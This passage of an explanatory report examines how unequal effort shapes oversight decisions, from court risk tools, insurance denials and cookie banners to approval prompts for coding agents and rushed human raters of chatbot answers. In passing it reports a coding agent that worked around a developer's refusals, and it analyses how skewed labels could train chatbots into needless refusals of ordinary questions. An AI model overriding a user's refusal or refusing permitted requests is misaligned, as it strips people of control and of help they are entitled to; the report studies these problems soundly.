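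McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing the algorithm to give the hard-to-override recommendation less often, or to give no recommendation at all in borderline cases. Without a recommendation, the judge has nothing to depart from and goes back to the 25% threshold. Another remedy would be to ask for a reason whichever way the official decides, as in the experiment with students' data analyses, so that agreeing no longer saves any writing.

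### Courts, child protection and housing

Real judges often depart from the recommendations of tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or offend again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence in *Man and Machine*. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time and made about as many mistakes in both directions as judges who did not see them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time.

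This counts against the idea that people simply defer to machines. It is weaker evidence about friction, because the organisations behind these tools generally stress that judges are free to disagree. Paperwork could still have the effect the model predicts.

The direction of the overrides is more troubling. Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates. Judges are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern is not universal. In the Virginia study, a defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with departures towards leniency, while being Black was associated with longer sentences.

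McLaughlin and Spiess's model offers one explanation for overrides towards detention. Everyone can see the judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have done nothing wrong. $\Delta_J$ is therefore large and $\Delta_R$ close to zero, so judges stick to recommendations to jail but feel free to ignore recommendations to release. Friction could offset this if it applied only to overrides towards detention. Requiring the same form for every override would also discourage overrides towards release, which judges already have more reason to avoid.

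Some overrides deserve protection. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. Requiring judges to explain their overrides could help if a court collected the reasons and compared them with outcomes. The court might find that the reason a judge gives most often does not predict misconduct.

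Requiring a supervisor's approval to overrule a tool can make its recommendation the easier choice, as happened in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls about possible neglect or abuse by predicting how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. Under the rules that came with the tool, the highest scores led to an investigation unless a supervisor overrode them, so investigating a family was easier than leaving it alone. The county defended the tool by pointing to its staff's discretion, and Green acknowledges an evaluation in which staff caught many of the tool's errors. The extra effort therefore did not stop them from using their judgement. But mistakes in either direction can be terrible, since a needless investigation frightens a family and a missed one may leave a child in danger.

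Overrides can also be scarce. In homelessness services, a caseworker can give a household more help than the rules suggest only if a place is available. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides to use over a period. The caseworker does best to use one only when the gain exceeds the value of saving it. Suppose two decisions remain and the caseworker has one override left. If half of all cases offer no gain from an override and the other half offer 10 on average, saving the override is worth 5, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain above 5.

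Doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting, so the override rate stays the same. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that overrides matter little. In records from St. Louis, when recent exits freed places in one kind of housing, caseworkers' departures from the usual pattern shifted towards it. Caseworkers also departed from the pattern more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules might explain that. Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed the pattern from past placements, so these caseworkers were not disagreeing with an actual machine.

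Officials who depart from a rule often know something it leaves out. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with software that flagged struggling students. They estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the software lacked, such as a student's money troubles. Their test can't prove that this knowledge made the difference, but people don't use such knowledge if acting on it takes too much effort.

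### When the machine proposes a denial

If insurance software recommends denying a claim, a doctor who approves the recommendation is refusing the patient coverage.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum (2023) reported that the US insurer Cigna used software to flag claims whose treatment did not match an approved list of diagnoses. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment and, because it took place after treatment, did not deny anyone care, but a denial could still leave the patient with the bill.

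If "refusing" means turning down the claim, this arrangement satisfies a rule that refusing should always be the easy answer. A rule that made it harder to accept the machine's proposal would instead make it harder to deny the claim. Patients cannot be relied on to correct the mistakes. They know their claims have been denied, unlike people who might have avoided harm if a robotaxi had been in service, but according to the same report, Cigna expected only about 5% of them to appeal.

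California requires more effort to deny care than to approve it. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, insurers can use software to help review requests for care and can approve them without a doctor. But only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. They must consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation.

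Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, adopted a similar safeguard in a pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators, and a licensed clinician has to review a request before the company can recommend refusing payment. The companies earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent. If a company keeps 10% of the savings from refusing a $1,000 treatment, and the clinician's review costs it $50, it still earns $50 from the refusal. Additional friction would have to cost the company at least another $50 per refusal to cancel that incentive, and it would also slow down correct refusals.

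Requiring a clinician is not enough, because doctors had already signed Cigna's denials. The more useful part of California's law is the duty to consider the individual patient. A regulator who finds denials signed every 1.2 seconds can be fairly sure that nobody considered the individual patients. Insurers could make the duty harder to evade by having the clinician state which fact in the patient's record rules out the treatment, since finding that fact takes some reading.

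### Human review in European law

Green objects to laws of this kind mainly because they assume people can do the checking. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does, but a token human signature can be enough to get round such a restriction. Fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies depend on, so the policies make faulty algorithms look respectable and shift the blame onto low-level staff. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm.

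Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review doesn't really contradict Green. Judges who override a third of recommendations are not simply approving whatever the machine suggests, but if their decisions are no better than before, the oversight has not achieved much. Green's argument is less convincing as a general claim about human checking, since people do much better on some screens than others. His demand for evidence before deployment would also be a good test for friction.

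Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, has the weakness that Green describes. It requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. But being able to override a system doesn't make people likely to do it, and knowing about automation bias does little to protect them from it.

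Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt some of the uses that matter most. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed it to December 2, 2027.

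Police use of face matches needs a check. Green cites research finding that London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong. Two officers looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake, which limits how much the second one adds. Still, the two-officer rule makes it harder to act against a person and leaves it easy to do nothing, which is usually the right balance when a face match is doubtful.

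### Effort should follow the harm

Whether yes or no should take more effort depends on what each word does to the person affected:

| Decision | What leads to the worse mistake | Where extra effort belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a cold | Yes to the doctor's order | On prescribing |
| Claim that software recommends denying | Yes to the software | On denying |
| Defendant whom software recommends releasing | Often no to the software | On detaining |
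| Face match | Yes to the software | On acting against the person |

The third row is the most open to dispute, because some defendants are dangerous and may kill someone if released. The case for making detention take more effort rests on the blame judges face for releasing someone dangerous, and it would be weaker in a court whose judges released people too readily.

If a designer requires a reason for every approval without asking what is being approved, the system will sometimes put the extra effort on the wrong decision. A safer rule names the outcome, as California's law does with "deny, delay or modify". That rule doesn't have to change if someone rewrites the software to recommend which claims to pay instead of which to reject.

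When both mistakes can do serious harm, as with a call about a child or a patient who may need two drugs that are dangerous together, neither answer should be easier than the other. The effort should go into reading the case, whatever the decision. If waiting is dangerous, the person who has to say yes needs a quick way to do it, unlike in Strom's trial, where a clinician with an urgent case had to look for a pharmacist.

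## What do consent banners and security warnings show about unequal effort?

Unequal effort is even more common when people make decisions for themselves online than when doctors and judges make decisions about others. Many websites make it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it, while browsers make it harder to open a suspicious page than to leave it.

### What one extra click does

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep a login or a shopping cart working, and others let advertisers follow the visitor from site to site. European law requires permission for the second kind, so websites show a consent banner.

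Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured how hiding the option to refuse affects consent. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. Some pop-ups had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page, while others moved "reject all" to the second. Moving the button raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People rarely went past the first page, which accounted for 93% of interactions.

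A newer and larger experiment also tested the reverse. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, showed randomly chosen banners to 563 US adults, on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. Some banners hid "reject all" behind a settings button, and others hid "accept all". Adding the estimated effects to the baseline gives these approximate results for ordinary browsing:

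| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both options visible | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" hidden | 18% | 23% | 52% |

Going through the settings menu added about four seconds to a decision that normally took seven. Farronato and colleagues value people's time at the average US wage, which makes those four seconds worth about four cents. Yet the extra step eliminated two thirds of the rejections, and three quarters on the assigned websites.

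Hiding "accept all" had a larger effect, but most of the people it deterred closed the banner instead of rejecting cookies. On most US websites, closing the banner leaves tracking on, although 52% of participants thought it meant refusing. If closing the banner always left tracking on, hiding "accept all" would have reduced the share of visits with full tracking only from 83% to about 70%, compared with a drop from 61% to 18% if closing meant refusal. Making approval harder may therefore achieve little if dismissing the request also counts as approval. Developers who find an approval prompt tiresome can similarly avoid it by switching the prompts off.

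Refusal rates on consent banners are a poor measure of what people want, because they change with the banner's design. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) analysed about 25 million choices on more than 6,000 sites that used banners from the supplier illow.io. When refusing took several clicks, fewer than 10% of people refused. After illow.io gave European visitors a one-click "reject all" button, about 20% refused. It then added an X that counted as refusal, blurred the page behind the banner and moved the banner to the centre of the screen. The refusal rate rose above 70%, then fell to 55% after illow.io removed the blur and moved the banner out of the way.

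The supplier did not randomise these changes, and its records leave out people who ignored the banner. But visitors' opinions about tracking probably didn't change that much within a year. Most visitors seem to have picked whatever closed the banner fastest, and only 0.22% opened the cookie or privacy policy.

Pre-ticked boxes can shift answers even further. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one, visitors could choose which categories of cookies to allow. Of those who submitted an answer, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when the boxes were empty. The ticks made refusing take more work, but they also made accepting look normal, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

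Utz and colleagues found that a minority of visitors declined, and that about as many did so when they had to untick five or six boxes as when they could click a single "decline" button. The boxes were in plain view, whereas in the other experiments "reject all" was hidden on another page, so searching for an option may deter people more than extra clicks do. That would be a reason not to hide the approve button on an agent's prompt, since a developer who can't find it learns nothing about the action.

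Changes to colour and order matter much less. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, putting "accept all" first or greying out the alternatives raised acceptance by less than four points. *SoK* (2023), a research review, likewise found that removing the opt-out button from the first page had the largest effect, raising consent rates by 20 to 30 points.

### The European rule of equal ease

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Consent must also be freely given through a clear positive act, which rules out pre-ticked boxes. The regulation does not separately require refusing to be as easy as accepting, but regulators have inferred this from the requirement that consent be free. The French regulator, the CNIL, included this rule in its 2020 cookie guidelines.

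Few websites followed the rule at first. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular UK sites in 2019 and found that only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. Half had no "reject all" button.

In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because visitors could accept cookies with one click but not refuse them as easily (ITPro, *Google, Facebook fined €210 million*). The companies had three months to fix this or face a further penalty of €100,000 a day. "Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting them," a CNIL official told reporters (Insurance Journal, 2022).

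*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* attributes illow.io's one-click "reject all" button to the CNIL's fines against two companies, so those fines helped to double refusals on sites the companies didn't own. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), an audit of 2,400 web domains over nine months, found that "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement actions.

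In September 2025 the CNIL imposed larger fines of €325 million on Google and €150 million on the online retailer Shein, according to MLex. These two fines make up nearly all of the €486.8 million in fines that the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists for 2025.

Several recent cases involve refusals that didn't work, rather than refusals that took too long. CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* explains a €750,000 fine for the publisher of Vanity Fair's French website, partly because its mechanisms for refusing and withdrawing consent were ineffective. In October 2026 France's highest administrative court upheld a €50 million fine against the telecoms company Orange. As Musset (2026) reports in *Publicités et cookies*, the court ruled that merely reading a cookie after a user has withdrawn consent breaks the law, even if nobody uses the data. (The fine also covered advertisements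 that resembled emails.)

The same month, the CNIL fined two companies in the Fnac retail group €7 million over a shopping app. Rijo (2026) reports in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* that the app kept sending data after users refused. About 37,400 people used the app each day. One tracker collected users' browsing history to recommend products and train the recommendation algorithm, according to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*. Refusing has no effect if the software ignores it, as happened to the developer whose coding agent worked around his refusals.

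Regulators allow the two options to look different. The CNIL's model banner from 2020 has a large "accept all" button in the bottom right corner, and an association complained that this steered people towards accepting. The same court rejected the complaint in 2026, according to Musset's *Vie privée sur Internet* (2026). If button design matters as little as Farronato and colleagues found, allowing this difference does users little harm compared with letting websites hide the refusal.

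Read literally, the French rule limits how hard refusing can be, but not how hard accepting can be. A website that asked visitors to type a sentence before accepting cookies would still make refusing at least as easy as accepting. But Nouwens and colleagues quote an adviser to the EU's top court who wanted the two choices to "be presented on an equal footing", which would count against unequal effort in either direction.

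### When a browser makes the dangerous choice harder

Browser security warnings are closer to the proposal for approval prompts, since they put the extra effort on the risky answer. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox and counted how often people continued anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The page may contain malware or be a phishing attempt | About 10% continued | About 25% continued |
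| The browser can't verify the site's security certificate | About 33% continued | 70.2% continued |

Most people heeded three of the four warnings, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. However, a full-page malware warning signals that something is wrong, while an ordinary approval prompt looks the same for safe and dangerous commands.

Effort explains only part of the pattern. Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, which fits the lower rate of people continuing in Firefox. But people continued past Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. And 84% of people who made the first two clicks on Firefox's certificate warning also made the third.

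Repetition may explain some of the remaining difference. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured site rather than an attack. Someone who has continued past the same warning on an office website many times without harm has some reason to do so again.

People who continue past a warning usually want to reach that page, while few visitors care much about a cookie banner. This may be why an extra click has a large effect on banner choices but little effect on people already two clicks into a warning. A developer facing an approval prompt usually wants the agent to finish its task, so requiring an extra click to approve would probably deter fewer approvals than the banner experiments suggest.

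A later redesign of Chrome's certificate warning increased caution without improving understanding. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues concluded that they had failed to write a warning people would understand. But they also gave users a bright button for leaving the page and put the option to continue behind an "Advanced" link. With this design, nearly 30% more users stayed away from the page, though the study gives no reason to think they became better at telling attacks from false alarms.

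### What lasts after many exposures

People can quickly stop paying attention to a warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them repeated security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling. The drop was smaller when the warning's appearance changed each time.

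Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a working week. Attention partly recovered between days but still declined over the week. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

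Varying a prompt's appearance makes people look at it without adding much work, which makes it attractive for coding agents. But it doesn't tell users whether a command is dangerous, and during a long coding session they could get used to any set of designs and stop noticing the changes.

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs designed to draw attention to important text. In one experiment, people dismissed the same dialog many times before one line changed to something important. Some versions blocked the usual answer briefly or until the person interacted with that line. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

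Everyone in that experiment had already seen the dialog many times, so it could not show whether the designs slowed habituation. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested people who had seen the dialog only a few times. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Designs that delayed people helped, but some still lost part of their effect with repetition.

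Only the two designs that made people type the changing line or move the pointer across it showed no statistically significant decline. The experiment could have missed a smaller decline, and it lasted only one short session. These designs might weaken over months of use, since Strom's hard prescribing alert lost some of its effect over several months.

Still, this is the best available evidence for typed confirmation. It supports having people type the part of a request that varies, such as the recipient of a file, rather than "yes" or "confirm", which would soon become a habit because it would be the same every time. Typing `old-results` would only help the developer notice that the agent had named the wrong directory.

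### Is a harder yes manipulative?

Someone might argue that if hiding "reject all" is manipulative, so is making approval harder. Both rely on people's reluctance to spend a few seconds, and neither necessarily gives them a reason to change their minds. On this view, a designer's good intentions don't make the method respectful.

In the banner experiments, when both options were on the first page, changing their order or colour shifted acceptance by less than four points, but hiding one of them shifted it by up to 46. Designers may not be able to avoid all influence on people's choices, but they can easily avoid most of it. This weakens the argument designers sometimes make that, because no layout is neutral, they might as well favour the safer choice.

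A better reply is that some kinds of effort help people decide. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an influence is manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. By that standard, hiding either the approve button or the refuse button is manipulative. Asking a developer to type the recipient's address before an agent sends a file is much less manipulative, because it draws the developer's attention to a relevant fact and lets them judge it. The Chrome redesign is harder to defend this way because it changed what people did but not what they understood, so its defenders have to rely on the harm it prevented.

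People can also choose the friction themselves. A developer who is careful in the morning might set a rule that requires typed confirmation for deletions late at night. This is no more manipulative than setting an alarm clock, as long as the developer can see and change the rule.

When someone else adds the friction, its legitimacy depends on who designs it, who bears the harm and whether the person can still choose freely:

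| Design | Who designs it | Who a wrong yes harms | Can the person still choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner that hides "reject all" | A website that may profit from a yes | Mainly the visitor | Only by finding the hidden option |
| Browser malware warning | A browser company with little to gain from the page | The visitor and sometimes others | Yes, after a few clicks |
| Agent prompt with typed confirmation | The agent's maker, the user or an employer | The user and often others | Yes, by typing a detail |

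The clearest problem with cookie banners is that the designer has an interest in what users choose. A company that sells an AI agent also benefits when work runs smoothly, so users should be more suspicious if it makes approval easy than if it adds effort. But a company may also add effort to protect itself. If users have to tick a box saying they have checked every command, the company can blame them when something goes wrong, even if the box didn't help them notice the danger.

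The case for making accepting and refusing equally easy is strongest when a choice mainly affects the person making it. When both options were visible, over 60% of participants in Farronato and colleagues' study accepted all cookies. Making acceptance harder would burden that majority, who don't prefer to refuse. In the study's economic model, the best banner shows every option openly, treats closing it as acceptance, and leaves users about $0.60 a week better off than typical US banners do.

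Letting people choose once in the browser's settings would be worth another $3.70 a week, mostly because it saves time. A single choice works better for cookies than for AI agents' actions. In the model, even people whose preferences varied between websites gained from choosing once, but the people who wrote rules in Yan's study were less well protected.

Farronato and colleagues deliberately leave out effects on other people, which are the strongest reason to make approval take more effort than refusal. When a developer lets an agent publish customers' records, the customers bear much of the harm, and they had no say in the decision. The developer's convenience counts for less in that case, as a doctor's does when prescribing for a patient. If the action would only delete the developer's own holiday photographs, the developer has a stronger claim to decide with one keypress, though some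 people would still want protection from a careless moment.

Freedom of choice also depends on the kind of effort. Typing an address takes most people a few seconds, but it may take much longer for someone who controls a computer by voice or has limited hand movement.

The European rule about withdrawing consent would suit agents too. If a user can approve a command for the rest of a session with one key, cancelling that approval should be just as easy. The folder permissions that Michael and Roesner could not revoke would break such a rule.

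## Does the speed of human rating tilt preference data towards refusal?

Raters who help train chatbots can choose either of two answers with one click, but checking one answer can take much more work than checking the other.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. One draft answer declines and suggests calling a doctor. The other gives a dose, a daily maximum and some warnings in 300 words. Reading at about 240 words a minute, a typical rater can finish the refusal in a few seconds but needs over a minute for the full answer. The rater should also look up the dose, because one wrong number could make the answer dangerous. To judge the refusal, the rater only has to decide whether declining was appropriate.

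If hurried raters tend to prefer refusals, a chatbot trained on their labels may learn to turn away parents with ordinary questions.

### What a hurried rater might do

A rater short of time might choose the refusal because it can't contain a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose. If someone audits the labels later, preferring a dangerous answer will also look worse than preferring an unhelpful one.

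But the rater might skim the full answer, find it fluent and well organised, and prefer it without noticing that it gives the adult dose. Rushed rating would then tilt the labels towards helping, even where the help is harmful.

The more tempting shortcut probably depends on what the rater has to decide. A widely used dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. A rater asked for the less harmful answer can choose the refusal without reading the alternative, while one asked for the more helpful answer can choose the full answer without reading it.

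Hurry could also make raters prefer both harmful answers and needless refusals more often. Suppose careful raters prefer the refusal for 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while hurried raters prefer it for 70% and 40%. The hurried raters' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, $d'$, is 0.78, compared with 2.12 for the careful raters, but their leaning towards refusal is almost the same.

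### How a tilt in the labels reaches the chatbot

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer. If $s_R$ is the refusal's score and $s_A$ is the full answer's,

$$P(\text{refusal preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_R - s_A)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. If raters prefer the refusal in a share $p$ of comparisons, the best-fitting difference $s_R - s_A$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

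Suppose careful raters prefer the refusal to the ibuprofen question 40% of the time, and hurried raters prefer it 70% of the time. If careful raters produce all the labels, the reward model scores the refusal 0.41 lower than the full answer. If hurried raters produce half the labels, the average preference for the refusal is 55%, and the model scores it 0.20 higher than the full answer, although careful raters mostly preferred the answer. At these rates, the refusal scores higher once hurried raters produce more than a third of the labels.

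Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical version, a number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the chatbot back, and the odds of refusing rather than answering become

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(s_R - s_A)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either answer, small differences in score have large effects:

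| Labels | Raters preferring the refusal | Score difference | Chatbot refuses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| Half hurried, with a slight tilt (55%) | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| Half hurried, with a strong tilt (70%) | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |

Real training seldom reaches this theoretical end point, and a chatbot has more than two possible answers, so the last column is less precise than it looks. But it shows that a tilt can matter even when the full answer still scores higher. The tilt could also spread to other requests, because a reward model learns from features that many answers share. If it learns to give higher scores to answers that begin with an apology, it can do so even on requests that no rater rushed.

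The same arithmetic applies when raters miss harm. If careful raters prefer the refusal to a harmful request 90% of the time and hurried raters 60%, an even mix of the two prefers it 75% of the time. The refusal's lead in score halves, from 2.20 to 1.10.

Collecting more labels does not remove this kind of tilt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument for raters under sustained stress. Errors cancel as labels accumulate if stress pushes raters in random directions, but they remain in the average if it pushes raters the same way for long periods, even when the raters work independently.

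Checking whether raters agree may not help either. In the ibuprofen example, two hurried raters would agree 58% of the time and two careful ones only 52%. A company that kept the raters who agreed most often would keep the hurried ones.

### How much time raters get

Some raters work under tight time limits. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg report that people rating Google's former chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. In that time, a rater could read a 300-word response about ibuprofen but would have less than two minutes left to check it.

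*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports a broader survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The respondents also did many kinds of data work besides comparing chatbot answers. The survey is good evidence that many raters feel rushed, but it doesn't show how rushing changes their labels.

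### Why crowd workers rewarded evasive answers

A well-known case of raters favouring refusals comes from Anthropic's early chatbots. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company wrote that an earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Once it had met an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowd workers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

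This matches the first prediction, but rushed rating isn't needed to explain it. When Anthropic collected the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the assistant and marked the more harmful of its two replies. "I can't answer that" would almost never be the more harmful one, however long a worker thought about it. The workers were answering correctly, but the question gave them no reason to reward a reply that engaged with the person and explained the problem.

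Bai and colleagues had a language model compare replies for harmlessness using written principles, while people continued to judge helpfulness. They also told the crowd workers who later compared the finished assistants to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Neither change gave raters more time per comparison. Developers now often use models as judges, so human fatigue doesn't affect those labels, although a badly worded principle can still favour refusals.

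### Harm that raters let through

The evidence for the second prediction is stronger. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A varied group of 123 people in the United States rated every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. An in-house expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked that label.

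The majority of the crowd disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe". The opposite happened in only 4%.

The sampling plan suggests that roughly half the conversations were unsafe by the expert label. If so, the crowd missed about 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others. That gives a $d'$ of about 1.15 and a $c$ of about 0.83, which indicates a strong lean towards approval. Both figures are close to those for the short approval prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

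The crowd was not wrong every time it disagreed with the experts. The questionnaire covered political topics and brand promotion as well as serious harm. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, but an ordinary person may see nothing unsafe in a chatbot that recommends a brand.

Aroyo and colleagues combined the ratings by majority vote, which also favoured "safe", since a conversation flagged by 40% of raters still passes. Individual raters chose "unsafe" 33% of the time, but on the assumption above, majority voting flagged only about 24% of conversations. A developer who wanted more caution could send a conversation to an expert whenever a third of raters object, without making anyone's task harder.

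It is unclear how much of the leniency came from speed. Raters took a median of two minutes to read a conversation of up to five turns and answer 16 safety questions. At that pace, rating all 350 conversations takes nearly 12 hours, long enough for attention to fade. The form also marked a conversation as unsafe only if the rater answered "yes" at least once, so a rater who clicked "no" to every question without thinking marked it as safe. But the raters judged one reply at a time and had no refusal to choose instead, so their leniency doesn't rule out a preference for refusals in direct comparisons.

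Raters can miss harm by not reading to the end. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers and recorded which words people uncovered with the mouse. The 300 participants each judged ten pairs. Although they were told to read carefully, they skipped the later parts of answers more often than the earlier parts. A wrong drug dose in the last paragraph would be easier to miss than one in the first.

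Participants reread something in about half of the trials. In 38% of trials they returned to the answer they eventually chose, and in 25% they returned to the one they rejected. They may have been making a final check, or looking for confirmation of a choice they had already made. All the pairs came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, so the experiment can't show whether people read refusals differently.

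There is also some evidence that less reliable raters are more lenient. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated requests for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Some gave very different scores to requests with the same meaning. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

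People who were more inconsistent than average rated requests about 13 points less harmful than others did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If hurrying makes people inconsistent, the lower harm ratings suggest that it also makes them more willing to let a chatbot help.

But Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary how much time people had. They mention time pressure as a cause of snap judgements, but they also report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. And people rated requests, so their ratings don't show which answers they would have preferred.

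Raters' stress could also skew labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that models trained by distressed raters will favour emotional support over refusal, because the raters themselves respond to warmth and reassurance. They have not tested this yet. If they are right, bad working conditions could lead a chatbot to comfort people when it should refuse their requests.

Together, the studies give more reason to expect hurried raters to miss harm than to favor refusals too often. But none of them isolates the effect of hurry, and missed harm had far more chance to show up in them than a preference for refusals did.

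### Why response times are hard to interpret

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, found that raters took almost the same time to judge harmlessness as helpfulness. They had 32 trained annotators make 2,100 judgements of each kind on pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Harmlessness judgements took 56.2 seconds on average and helpfulness judgements 57.4 seconds, though the median was one second longer for harmlessness. If harmlessness judgements had been much faster, that might have suggested raters were choosing refusals without reading the alternative.

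This suggests that raters don't generally rush harmlessness judgements, at least when they are professionals who could take breaks between batches. But the averages combine pairs with and without a refusal, so slow judgements of pairs with two full answers could offset quick judgements of pairs with a refusal.

The annotators could also choose "neutral", and did so in 44% of harmlessness judgements, compared with 31% of helpfulness judgements. Many preference datasets don't offer this option. A rater who has no preference but must pick an answer can easily default to the refusal on the grounds that it can't hurt anyone. Suppose 44% of raters had no preference and chose the refusal 70% of the time, while the rest split evenly. In pairs with one refusal and one full answer, the refusal would then be chosen about 59% of the time. A neutral option might therefore prevent some of the tilt even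 if raters remain hurried.

Individual response times are also hard to interpret. A fast label can mean that the rater didn't read the answers, or that one answer was obviously better. De Langis and colleagues found that raters agreed less with each other when they took longer, probably because the harder pairs took more time, but rereading was associated with higher agreement. A company that discarded its fastest labels could therefore lose many of its clearest ones.

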